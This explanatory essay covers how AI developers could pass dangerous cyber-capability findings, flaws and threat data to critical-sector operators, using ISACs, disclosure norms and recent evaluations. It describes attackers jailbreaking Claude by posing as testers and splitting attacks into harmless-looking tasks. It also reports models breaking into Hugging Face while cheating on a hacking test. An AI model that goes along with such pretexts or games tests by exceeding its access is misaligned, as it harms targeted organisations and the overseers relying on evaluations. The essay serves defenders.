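# How AI developers should share dangerous capability findings with critical-sector defenders

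## Frontier developers, infrastructure operators and the centres that share warnings

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies test their models before release, and some of the tests look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into other people's computers. The developer is therefore often the first to know about a new danger. The people who would have to deal with it work at power companies, water utilities, hospitals and banks. How developers should share what they know with these operators is an unsettled question in AI governance, and some of the institutions that might relay the warnings are older than the AI companies.

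### What developers test for

Researchers call such a test a dangerous capability evaluation. In a simple one for hacking, the testers put a program on an isolated computer, give the model the program's code, and ask it to find a security flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Then they run the exploit to see whether it works. They repeat this over many programs to get a success rate, which they can compare with that of earlier models.

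Testers can also try a model on software in real use. Anthropic did this in early 2026 with an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw would have let anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

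The flaw in OpenBSD is a vulnerability, and the maintainers have patched it. A capability finding is evidence, usually from a test, that a model can do something that could cause serious harm. One example is evidence that a model can find such flaws with almost no human help, an ability that patching OpenBSD does not remove.

### Who runs the critical sectors

American policy has had a test for "critical" infrastructure since July 1996, when President Bill Clinton signed an executive order covering systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's defence or economic security, according to the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. The order listed eight categories: telecommunications, electrical power, gas and oil, banking and finance, transport, water supply, emergency services and the continuity of government. The Clinton Administration (1998) later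 gave each sector a lead federal agency. The Treasury took banks, the Environmental Protection Agency took water, and the health department took public health and personal health services.

AI companies are not on these lists, so for now a developer that wants to warn power companies is outside the system the government built for sharing such warnings. Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging the government to add them. The group wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps operators defend themselves, to be in charge of the new sector's security. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) adds that designation would give the sector access to federal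 resources and tools, but that the choice of a lead agency could be contentious because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

The federal government owns little of this infrastructure. American banks are private companies, investor-owned utilities supply most electricity customers, and cities or local districts run many of the water systems. The Clinton administration preferred voluntary participation and market incentives, and kept regulation for cases where the market had materially failed. As a result, a warning has to reach a very large number of separate organisations, each of which decides for itself how to respond.

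Utilities have struggled with cyber threats since the 1990s, when they began connecting their systems to the internet, according to *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). The study mainly covers the AI that operators are now installing in their own systems, but its comparison of the stakes also applies to attacks. A failure at a bank might mean an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at an electric or water utility can leave people without power or water.

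### Where the sharing centres came from

President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 on 22 May 1998 to address the problem of many scattered operators. It told officials to "strongly encourage" owners and operators to set up an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. The centre would gather companies' reports of attacks and weaknesses, analyse them, remove sensitive details, and send the results to the rest of industry and to a warning centre at the FBI. It would also pass government warnings to companies. The directive suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, so that the centre would have technical expertise but no regulatory or policing role. It left the design to the private sector.

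The directive describes a single centre, but industry built many. There were 15 by April 2004, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. No two sectors had organised theirs in quite the same way. Finance, information technology and water charged tiered fees, while other centres relied on a trade association, federal grants or members who gave their time. The centres also started at different times. GAO dates the financial centre to October 1999, which makes it the only one of the 15 from that year. Telecommunications followed in January 2000, electricity in October 2000 and water in December 2002, and the health sector was still trying to set one up in 2004. The centres continued to operate after President George W. Bush replaced Directive 63 with a new directive in December 2003.

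The financial centre, FS-ISAC, remains the best known, with more than 5,000 member firms. Its members sometimes do more than send each other alerts. Denise Anderson, who now runs the health sector's centre, told a conference panel about an example from 2012 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Hackers linked to Iran were flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic and knocked out a small Midwestern community bank by mistake, because it shared its name with a large institution. FS-ISAC members sent staff to the bank and helped it restart.

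### The path of one alert

Suppose a bank notices that its employees are getting emails that link to a fake login page. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* set out what can happen next. Reporting is voluntary, but if the bank does report, it posts the details in the centre's threat-sharing app or emails them to the centre's analysts. Software confirms the sender's identity and extracts technical traces of the attack, such as the address of the fake page and the server behind it. It then checks these against earlier reports and outside databases.

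Analysts then assess the submission and prepare an alert, leaving out the bank's name unless the bank explicitly agrees to be named. Anderson recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days banks were reluctant to put their names to anything. The alert carries a handling label and goes to pre-set groups of members, based on factors such as region, membership tier and shared interests. Members who pay for it, or whose tier includes it, also get the technical traces in a feed that their security systems can read directly. A US community institution or credit union with under $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only the alerts the centre considers critical to the whole sector.

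FS-ISAC keeps financial regulators out of these channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect their own agency's systems. It exchanges warnings with government cyber agencies and police forces, but gives them a member's information only with that member's explicit permission. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* describes liaison staff who anonymise the data where necessary.

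The handling label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. Whoever supplies the information picks the label and so decides how far it may travel. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels and one stricter variant:

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting |
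| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

FS-ISAC's *Who we are* calls the Traffic Light Protocol the centre's "trust model", and the centre treats unlabelled information as AMBER. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) notes that the labels have no legal force of their own, but FS-ISAC's membership agreement binds firms to the handling rules even after they leave.

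A developer could easily get the difference between the two kinds of AMBER wrong. According to CISA, a sharing centre's managers may pass an AMBER warning on to members, but must keep an AMBER+STRICT warning to themselves until the source gives permission. CISA's guidance also requires an operator to ask the source before showing an AMBER warning to the outside firm that handles its cybersecurity, which is awkward for a small utility with no security staff of its own. FS-ISAC, by contrast, lets members show AMBER material to service providers who are under a contractual duty of confidentiality.

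### Telling the maker first

Security researchers have a separate custom for software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details once the fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) explains the reasoning through the term "0-day", a flaw that is not yet public, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. Publishing the details too early would let attackers exploit the flaw while everyone else was still exposed.

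Anthropic followed this custom with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. It reported the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws to the maintainers and described them publicly only after patches existed. For many unfixed flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details now. This custom works because each flaw is in a particular piece of software that somebody maintains. But a capability finding isn't tied to one piece of software. If a model turns out to be good at breaking into industrial control equipment in general, there may be no single maker to tell and no patch to wait for.

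Brundage and colleagues considered that gap in their 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-written by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive. One idea in its appendix on further research is to share information about hazardous AI capabilities only with trusted parties, and they name the sector sharing centres as a "somewhat analogous" arrangement. Members might have to show good security routines or accept random inspections by one another. The group had in mind sharing the capabilities themselves, such as automated hacking tools, at least as much as warnings about them. They only sketched the idea, and left open what the existing centres had achieved and whether any of it would carry over to AI.

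### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company judged that the model could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction necessary. The reason given in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, is that the software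 industry needs time to prepare.

That time is the head start, the interval between a developer discovering a capability and attackers getting hold of it. Anthropic expected it to be short, warning that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Yet the launch partners it named were nearly all technology and security companies, along with one bank, JPMorganChase, and included no water utility, hospital or power company. Some of the more than 40 further organisations may have been closer to running such services, but Anthropic described them as builders or maintainers of critical software, and most utilities buy their software. In July Rebecca Hersman argued for a dedicated centre to pool information on AI threats (Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*), a year after the US government had proposed an AI-ISAC.

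Several of the difficulties facing any such channel are as old as the sharing centres. In an annex to Directive 63 the Clinton Administration ordered studies of the liability that companies might incur by sharing, of other legal obstacles, and of ways to circulate warnings without informing "those who will misuse it". When GAO interviewed the centres six years later, they were still trying to sign up more of their sectors and to build enough trust for members to talk. For a channel between AI developers and operators, the difficulties come down to six tests:

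1. Does it reach those who can act? A small water utility may not belong to any sharing centre, and may need its equipment supplier to make the fix.
2. Does it keep secrets? Details that help an operator prepare can also help an attacker.
3. Does it survive free riding, where members take what others share and contribute little or nothing?
4. Does it earn trust? Developers have to believe that recipients will respect the limits on a warning, and operators have to believe that the warning is worth acting on.
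5. Does it fit liability law? A company may keep quiet if it fears that its own warning will reappear as evidence in a lawsuit, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects only certain kinds of sharing.
6. Does it fit antitrust law? Frontier developers compete with one another, and competitors who meet to exchange information must stay clear of collusion. FS-ISAC, for one, forbids its members to discuss prices or to organise boycotts of a supplier.

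## What a developer can tell an operator

How well a channel does on these six tests depends partly on what the developer sends through it. A developer has four quite different things to offer:

- **A capability finding**, such as evidence that a model can take over a company's network without human help.
- **A specific software flaw** that a model found in one product, like the OpenBSD flaw.
- **Threat data**, meaning information about real misuse: who did what, by which method, and with which technical traces.
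- **Use of the model itself**, so that the operator can look for weaknesses in its own systems.

| | Who can act on it | How fast it goes stale | What a leak does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | Security managers, equipment makers, agencies that write guidance | Within months, as other models catch up | Shows attackers what is worth trying |
| Software flaw | The maker, until a fix exists; then everyone who runs the product | Slowly: it stays dangerous on every machine that nobody has patched | Lets attackers in before there is a fix |
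| Threat data | Staff who monitor a network | Quickly for technical traces, slowly for methods | Warns the attackers, and may expose victims |
| Use of the model | Organisations with engineers to run it and fix what it finds | When similar models go on general sale | Gives attackers the tool |

The legal protections differ too, and they fit threat data more easily than capability findings.

Reassuring capability findings go out of date fastest. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The Decoder reported that the model stalled in the ordinary office network and never reached the control equipment. In May, a newer version of Mythos solved the simulation, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. A grid company relying on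 the April result would have had outdated information about a month later. An alarming finding stays true, but it is less useful as a warning once attackers have similar models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that most assessments expect China to have such models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already.

A leak about a flaw is most dangerous before the flaw is fixed. Finders often give the maker 90 days to fix it, and Tech Brew described 90-day deadlines in Project Glasswing. According to teiss, the programme's partners had asked Anthropic for confidentiality terms because they feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic later loosened the terms so that partners could share findings outside the programme. The danger continues after the fix comes out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes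 how criminals race to exploit newly patched flaws on machines that haven't been updated.

The technical traces in threat data, which security staff call indicators of compromise, can go out of date almost immediately. Typical ones are the address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a piece of malware. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until nothing detected it. Knowledge of attackers' methods lasts longer. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

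Of the four, only using the model lets an operator learn something the developer doesn't know, such as which of a hospital's servers has a forgotten administrator account. It also requires the most from the operator.

### The Frontier Model Forum's categories

AI companies already have a scheme for sorting what they share, but they designed it mainly for one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

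- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier AI models. Examples are jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** to frontier AI models, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

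The Forum's "vulnerabilities" and "threats" categories are about protecting AI models. If a model finds a flaw in a substation controller, the "vulnerabilities" category doesn't cover it, although an engineer at a power company would probably assume it does. Only the "capabilities of concern" category covers danger to things like power grids, and it corresponds to the capability finding.

The threats category is harder to judge. Someone who tricks a model into attacking a chemical company has manipulated the model, so the trick fits the definition. But the chemical company mostly needs the addresses of the attacker's servers, and the definition less clearly covers those. The permitted uses also favor the AI companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, all of them are meant to make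 frontier AI safer and more secure. That scope is sensible for an agreement among AI developers, but a water utility would receive little under it.

The brief is more useful to operators for its definitions of three activities that people often confuse:

- *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange, usually in both directions, that helps everyone learn and prevent harm.
- *Incident reporting* starts with a specific event that meets a set definition. The company then formally notifies an authority, usually because a law or order requires it.
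- *Incident response* is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time.

A capability finding falls under information sharing. Because it comes from a test rather than an attack, a law on incident reporting won't cover it unless the drafters included test results. A detected attack can involve all three activities, since the developer may ban the attacker's accounts (response), notify the authorities (reporting) and later publish what it learned (sharing).

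These definitions barely mention operators. The Forum describes information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, though it says sharing can also happen "across sectors". It lists "affected parties" only under incident response, which comes after an attack.

### What a security team gets from a published evaluation

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports in some detail how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a mock network for practising attacks). The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with power stations.

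AISI started each model on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. The model's only goal was to get administrator control of the research division's Windows systems. AISI had planted no weaknesses, and the defences included separate administrator workstations, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine to block malicious activity. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, so the five hours in Constantin's headline is not typical.

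A hospital's security team could use this finding to update its risk assessment. If the assessment assumes that only a skilled group with weeks to spare could get from one infected laptop to control of the whole network, the team has good reason to rewrite it, because the models in AISI's tests did this in a night for $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer shouldn't get the same result, but the hospital has to plan for attackers who get hold of a comparable model without safeguards.

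The team could also pay someone to watch for alerts overnight. Nobody was defending AISI's network while the models worked, and 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. Some evidence suggests that staff would notice. The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 52% on evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though the newer model did better at finding and exploiting flaws. The NCSC also finds that current AI-driven attacks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that this may change.

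AISI's caveats include the most practical finding for the team. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz correctly presents this as a flaw in the test, but a hospital's network staff can also check their own routers for the same misconfiguration in an ordinary working day.

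The tests leave other questions unanswered. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, so a hospital that uses it can't tell how much it would have helped. The mock network also had no cloud services and none of the old equipment common in hospitals. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into "fully hardened" targets, but in AISI's test the same model broke into a network with strong defences every time. The two testers probably mean different things by strong defences, so an operator needs the list of defences in each test more than the overall result.

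Zero Energy offers very little to the engineers who run a grid's control systems. The Cooling Tower result from May is more relevant to them. For a small utility, the relevant warning came in April, when AISI found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. A utility with a network like that learns little from hearing that models can now beat better-defended ones.

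Government agencies have turned such findings into instructions. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day it was published with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many office computers can realistically be patched that quickly, but this is often impossible for operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and turbines, because an update may mean stopping the equipment. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), published information on the risks two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and three weeks later it described what such models could and could not do.

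Much of this advice is at least ten years old. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that after the April test AISI recommended regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and logging. The capability finding adds a reason to do these things this quarter, which may be enough to win an argument about the budget.

### The espionage report of November 2025

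Anthropic's best-known threat data drew nearly the opposite complaint, that it was vivid but gave defenders little they could use. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

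The report explains the method at some length. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scanned the target, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made things up, including passwords that didn't work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. It informed authorities and affected organisations "as appropriate". It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign. The next day it corrected its summary, which had said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The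 corrected version says that at the peak of the attack the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools and server addresses. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that when investigators publish these details, other organisations can search their own records for them. Without them, a company that wondered whether the same group had attacked it had no way to check. Murray contrasts the report with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from CISA and agencies in other countries, which included detailed indicators.

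Security practitioners were blunter. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," and added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and an account of where the model had failed. A commentator in SC Media, however, found the technical details valuable for threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might strike.

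Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with Anthropic. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," Klein told CyberScoop.

This answers the charge that Anthropic kept the indicators to itself, but it doesn't help a chemical manufacturer without an agreement. Anthropic would presumably have told the manufacturer if Claude's logs showed an attack on it, but those logs cover only what the group did through Claude. If the group had used the same servers against the manufacturer with other tools, Anthropic might never have known, and the manufacturer couldn't have checked. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques also implies that a list of the group's tools would have identified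 very little, because they were mostly standard open-source tools that many attackers and legitimate testers also use. The server addresses would have been more useful, for as long as the group kept using them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further. It names the malware that the suspected Russian group used, gives a web domain registered by a different, criminal operator, and has a heading for indicators of compromise. According to an Associated Press story on WDBO, it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which were among the things Easterly had asked for.

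### Four messages to a water utility

The Forum's brief warns against sending people information without context or clear relevance to their decisions. A developer could easily make this mistake. Suppose a developer finds that a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, the small computer that starts a pump or opens a valve. It wants to tell a water utility with six employees. A contractor looks after the utility's office computers, and an engineering firm services the controllers.

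As a capability finding, the message might read:

> In our tests, a new model took over, without human help, a type of controller that many water utilities use. We expect other companies' models to be able to do this within a year.

The manager can't do much with this by Monday except forward it. One more sentence would help: "Ask the firm that services your controllers whether anyone can reach them from the internet, and if so, disconnect them." The firm could probably do that over the weekend. But an AI developer may not be the right one to write that sentence, because the utility might depend on the same connection to watch a remote pumping station at night. Somebody who knows water systems would think to ask about that.

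As a notice about a specific flaw, it might read:

> The controller named below has a serious flaw in all software before version 5.2. The maker released a fix this morning. Install it at your next planned shutdown, and keep remote access off until then.

The utility can act on this message by Monday. Someone checks the version number, and if it is old, the engineering firm switches off remote access. The fix can wait until the shutdown. But the developer can't send the message until the maker has a fix, and the developer may not have a specific flaw to report.

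Threat data would look different again:

> We have banned a customer who was using our model to look for controllers like yours at water utilities. The connections came from the three addresses below. Block them, search your firewall records since 1 October for them, and ring this number if you find a match.

A message listing an attacker's addresses is the quickest to act on. The contractor can block three addresses in a few minutes on Friday and, if the utility has kept its records, can also search them for those addresses. Finding no match would prove little, since attackers can change servers. The developer can write this message only if it has caught an attacker, because a test in its own laboratory doesn't produce any attacker's addresses.

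An offer to use the model might read:

> You can apply to use our model to test your own controllers. You will need a spare controller that is not connected to live pumps and an engineer who can check the results.

The utility usually has neither. The developer would do better to make this offer to the controller's maker, or to the engineering firm, which may maintain the same equipment at dozens of other utilities.

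## The argument for warning operators early

Sending a message like these makes sense only if it leaves the utility safer than silence would. For a capability finding, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer learns of a capability before attackers have it.
2. The head start is long enough to use.
3. Operators who are told can reduce the harm in that time.
4. Telling them does not help attackers enough to cancel the gain.

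The first three are about time: when the developer learns of the capability, when attackers gain it, and how much an operator can do in between. The fourth depends on who receives the warning and whether they keep it confidential.

### The 2024 proposal

The fullest version of the argument dates from June 2024, when a group of researchers proposed a system for the "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities", meaning capabilities that can help attackers or defenders. They based it loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities, and revised the design in response to the experts' criticism. They don't describe any of the interviewees as running a power grid, a hospital or a water system.

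The system has three roles. Finders, who are usually developers but can also be outside testers or government evaluators, discover a capability and report it. A coordinator, preferably a federal office, collects and ranks the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, who act on them. The group mostly had government agencies in mind as defenders, with a lead agency for each type of danger (CISA for hacking) that would bring in other agencies and companies. Operators come at the end of this chain, and the proposal includes little detail on how a warning would get from CISA to a six-person utility.

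The group named four gaps that stood in the way in 2024:

- An evaluation gap: tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and nobody had agreed which results counted as dangerous.
- A reporting gap: companies had reasons to keep quiet, such as the fear of leaking trade secrets or damaging their reputation.
- A coordination gap: no federal body had both the task and the resources to collect reports and send them on.
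- A defence gap: for some dangers, such as a model that deceives people, no agency clearly owned the response.

Tests for hacking ability have improved a lot since then, as AISI's mock networks show. Better tests don't close the other gaps, which are institutional.

The group thought early warning could work if attackers either didn't yet know that the capability existed or couldn't get a model that had it. Attackers can find out through a leak, a spy or a careless social media post. They can get access if somebody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a developer publishes them too early, or another company trains a model that is as good.

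A report to the coordinator would identify the model and its developer, state how sensitive the information is, and list every dangerous capability test with its result. It would also describe the developer's safeguards, its plans for responding to an incident, and the computing power behind the model. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques, because thieves could use those to build a competing system. This list suits an office that has to judge how serious a finding is, but it doesn't include which controllers the model had attacked or what to switch off, which a water utility would want to know.

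The group estimated that the coordinator would cost about $8 million a year, including $6 million for 15 staff. It would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at $8,000 to $80,000 each. The group expected most reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, each testing several capabilities roughly once a quarter. The estimate covers only reports about capabilities. Handling the software flaws that models find would be a much bigger job, since Mythos Preview alone had found thousands by April 2026.

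### The scenario and the events of 2026

In a fictional example from the proposal, a developer discovers partway through training that its new model is far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its own security. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in several sectors so they can be patched. Over the next year, attacks on infrastructure succeed much less often. A hostile country builds a similar model a year later but achieves almost nothing with it.

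The first part of the story came true within two years, with Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that the model also chained several flaws together into longer attacks. As in the story, the developer knew what the model could do before release.

Anthropic, rather than a government coordinator, later chose who got early access, and few of the organisations it named run critical services. It announced the capability publicly on the day it launched the programme, so the capability was no longer secret and restricted access was the only protection left. One advantage of the announcement was that operators outside the programme, and agencies such as Australia's ASD, heard the news at the same time as everyone else.

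Organisations did search for flaws on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A month later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judged that the strongest models had so far probably been good for security overall, most likely because access was limited.

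The 2024 scenario had allowed a quiet year for repairs, but less than seven months after Anthropic's announcement there was a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, described it in late October and said people were calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Incident responders were reportedly strained, which he read as a sign that the system was working.

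### Whether the developer knows first

Some critics of the Mythos announcement thought attackers already had most of what they needed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the evidence for this view. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. They had already checked the code with several AI tools, and their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better. IAPS, a think tank that treats Mythos as a serious national security risk, also notes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025.

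If these critics are right, a warning in April 2026 was late. Epoch AI argues that they are right about finding flaws but not about writing exploits, and an attacker needs to do both. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, into an index and plotted the scores against time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

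Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the jump in discoveries may partly reflect more searching. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, and both save human time.

So Anthropic did know something new in April: a model can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. It was already known that models can find flaws, but this narrower finding gives an operator such as a hospital a reason to speed up its patching.

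Developers can also misjudge their own models. Epoch AI points out that testers worked with two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the one that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. A warning based on the early version would have been too mild.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this should have surprised nobody, because several independent tests had already pointed to it. Those results were available in time, but someone still had to act on them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the government regularly interview developers'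 staff and place auditors inside the companies, so that officials depend less on a developer's own judgement about what to report.

### How long the head start lasts

Rival companies caught up quickly. By July, about three months after the Mythos announcement, Epoch AI counted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap over the earlier trend. This didn't immediately give attackers the capability, because OpenAI also restricts who can use its models for hacking.

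Open-weight models are the greater worry because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't ban them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it was level with Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI later found, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the next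 version, GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. IAPS gives a similar figure of seven months for Chinese models in general.

Some people think the time an early warning gives operators is already too short to matter. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action on AI threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it as an admission that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

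That may be true in the long run, but it was premature in June. GLM-5.2 was comparable to models from before Mythos. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Defenders still had some time to act, though it was going to run out.

It is harder to say how long operators have before an open-weight model matches Mythos. The usual lag of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, would end between early August and early November 2026. Matching Mythos could take longer because it was well ahead of the trend, but Epoch AI warned in July that such a break in the trend makes the old lag a poor guide. AI hacking ability is also improving faster. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026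 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace. If the faster pace continues, an open-weight model five months behind will still be far more dangerous than one that was five months behind in 2025.

How quickly the developer reports also matters. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the 2025 espionage campaign. The same delay with a capability finding would use up half of a four-month head start. But AISI's comparison uses release dates, so a developer that discovers a capability during training, as in the 2024 scenario, could add some weeks or months to the head start by reporting it then.

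Four to seven months is enough time for some jobs but not others. An operator can take a controller off the internet in a weekend, but replacing all the controllers in a water system can take years, mostly because of the wait for funding. Developers who warn operators should therefore ask for work that can be finished in the time available.

### Whether warned organisations act

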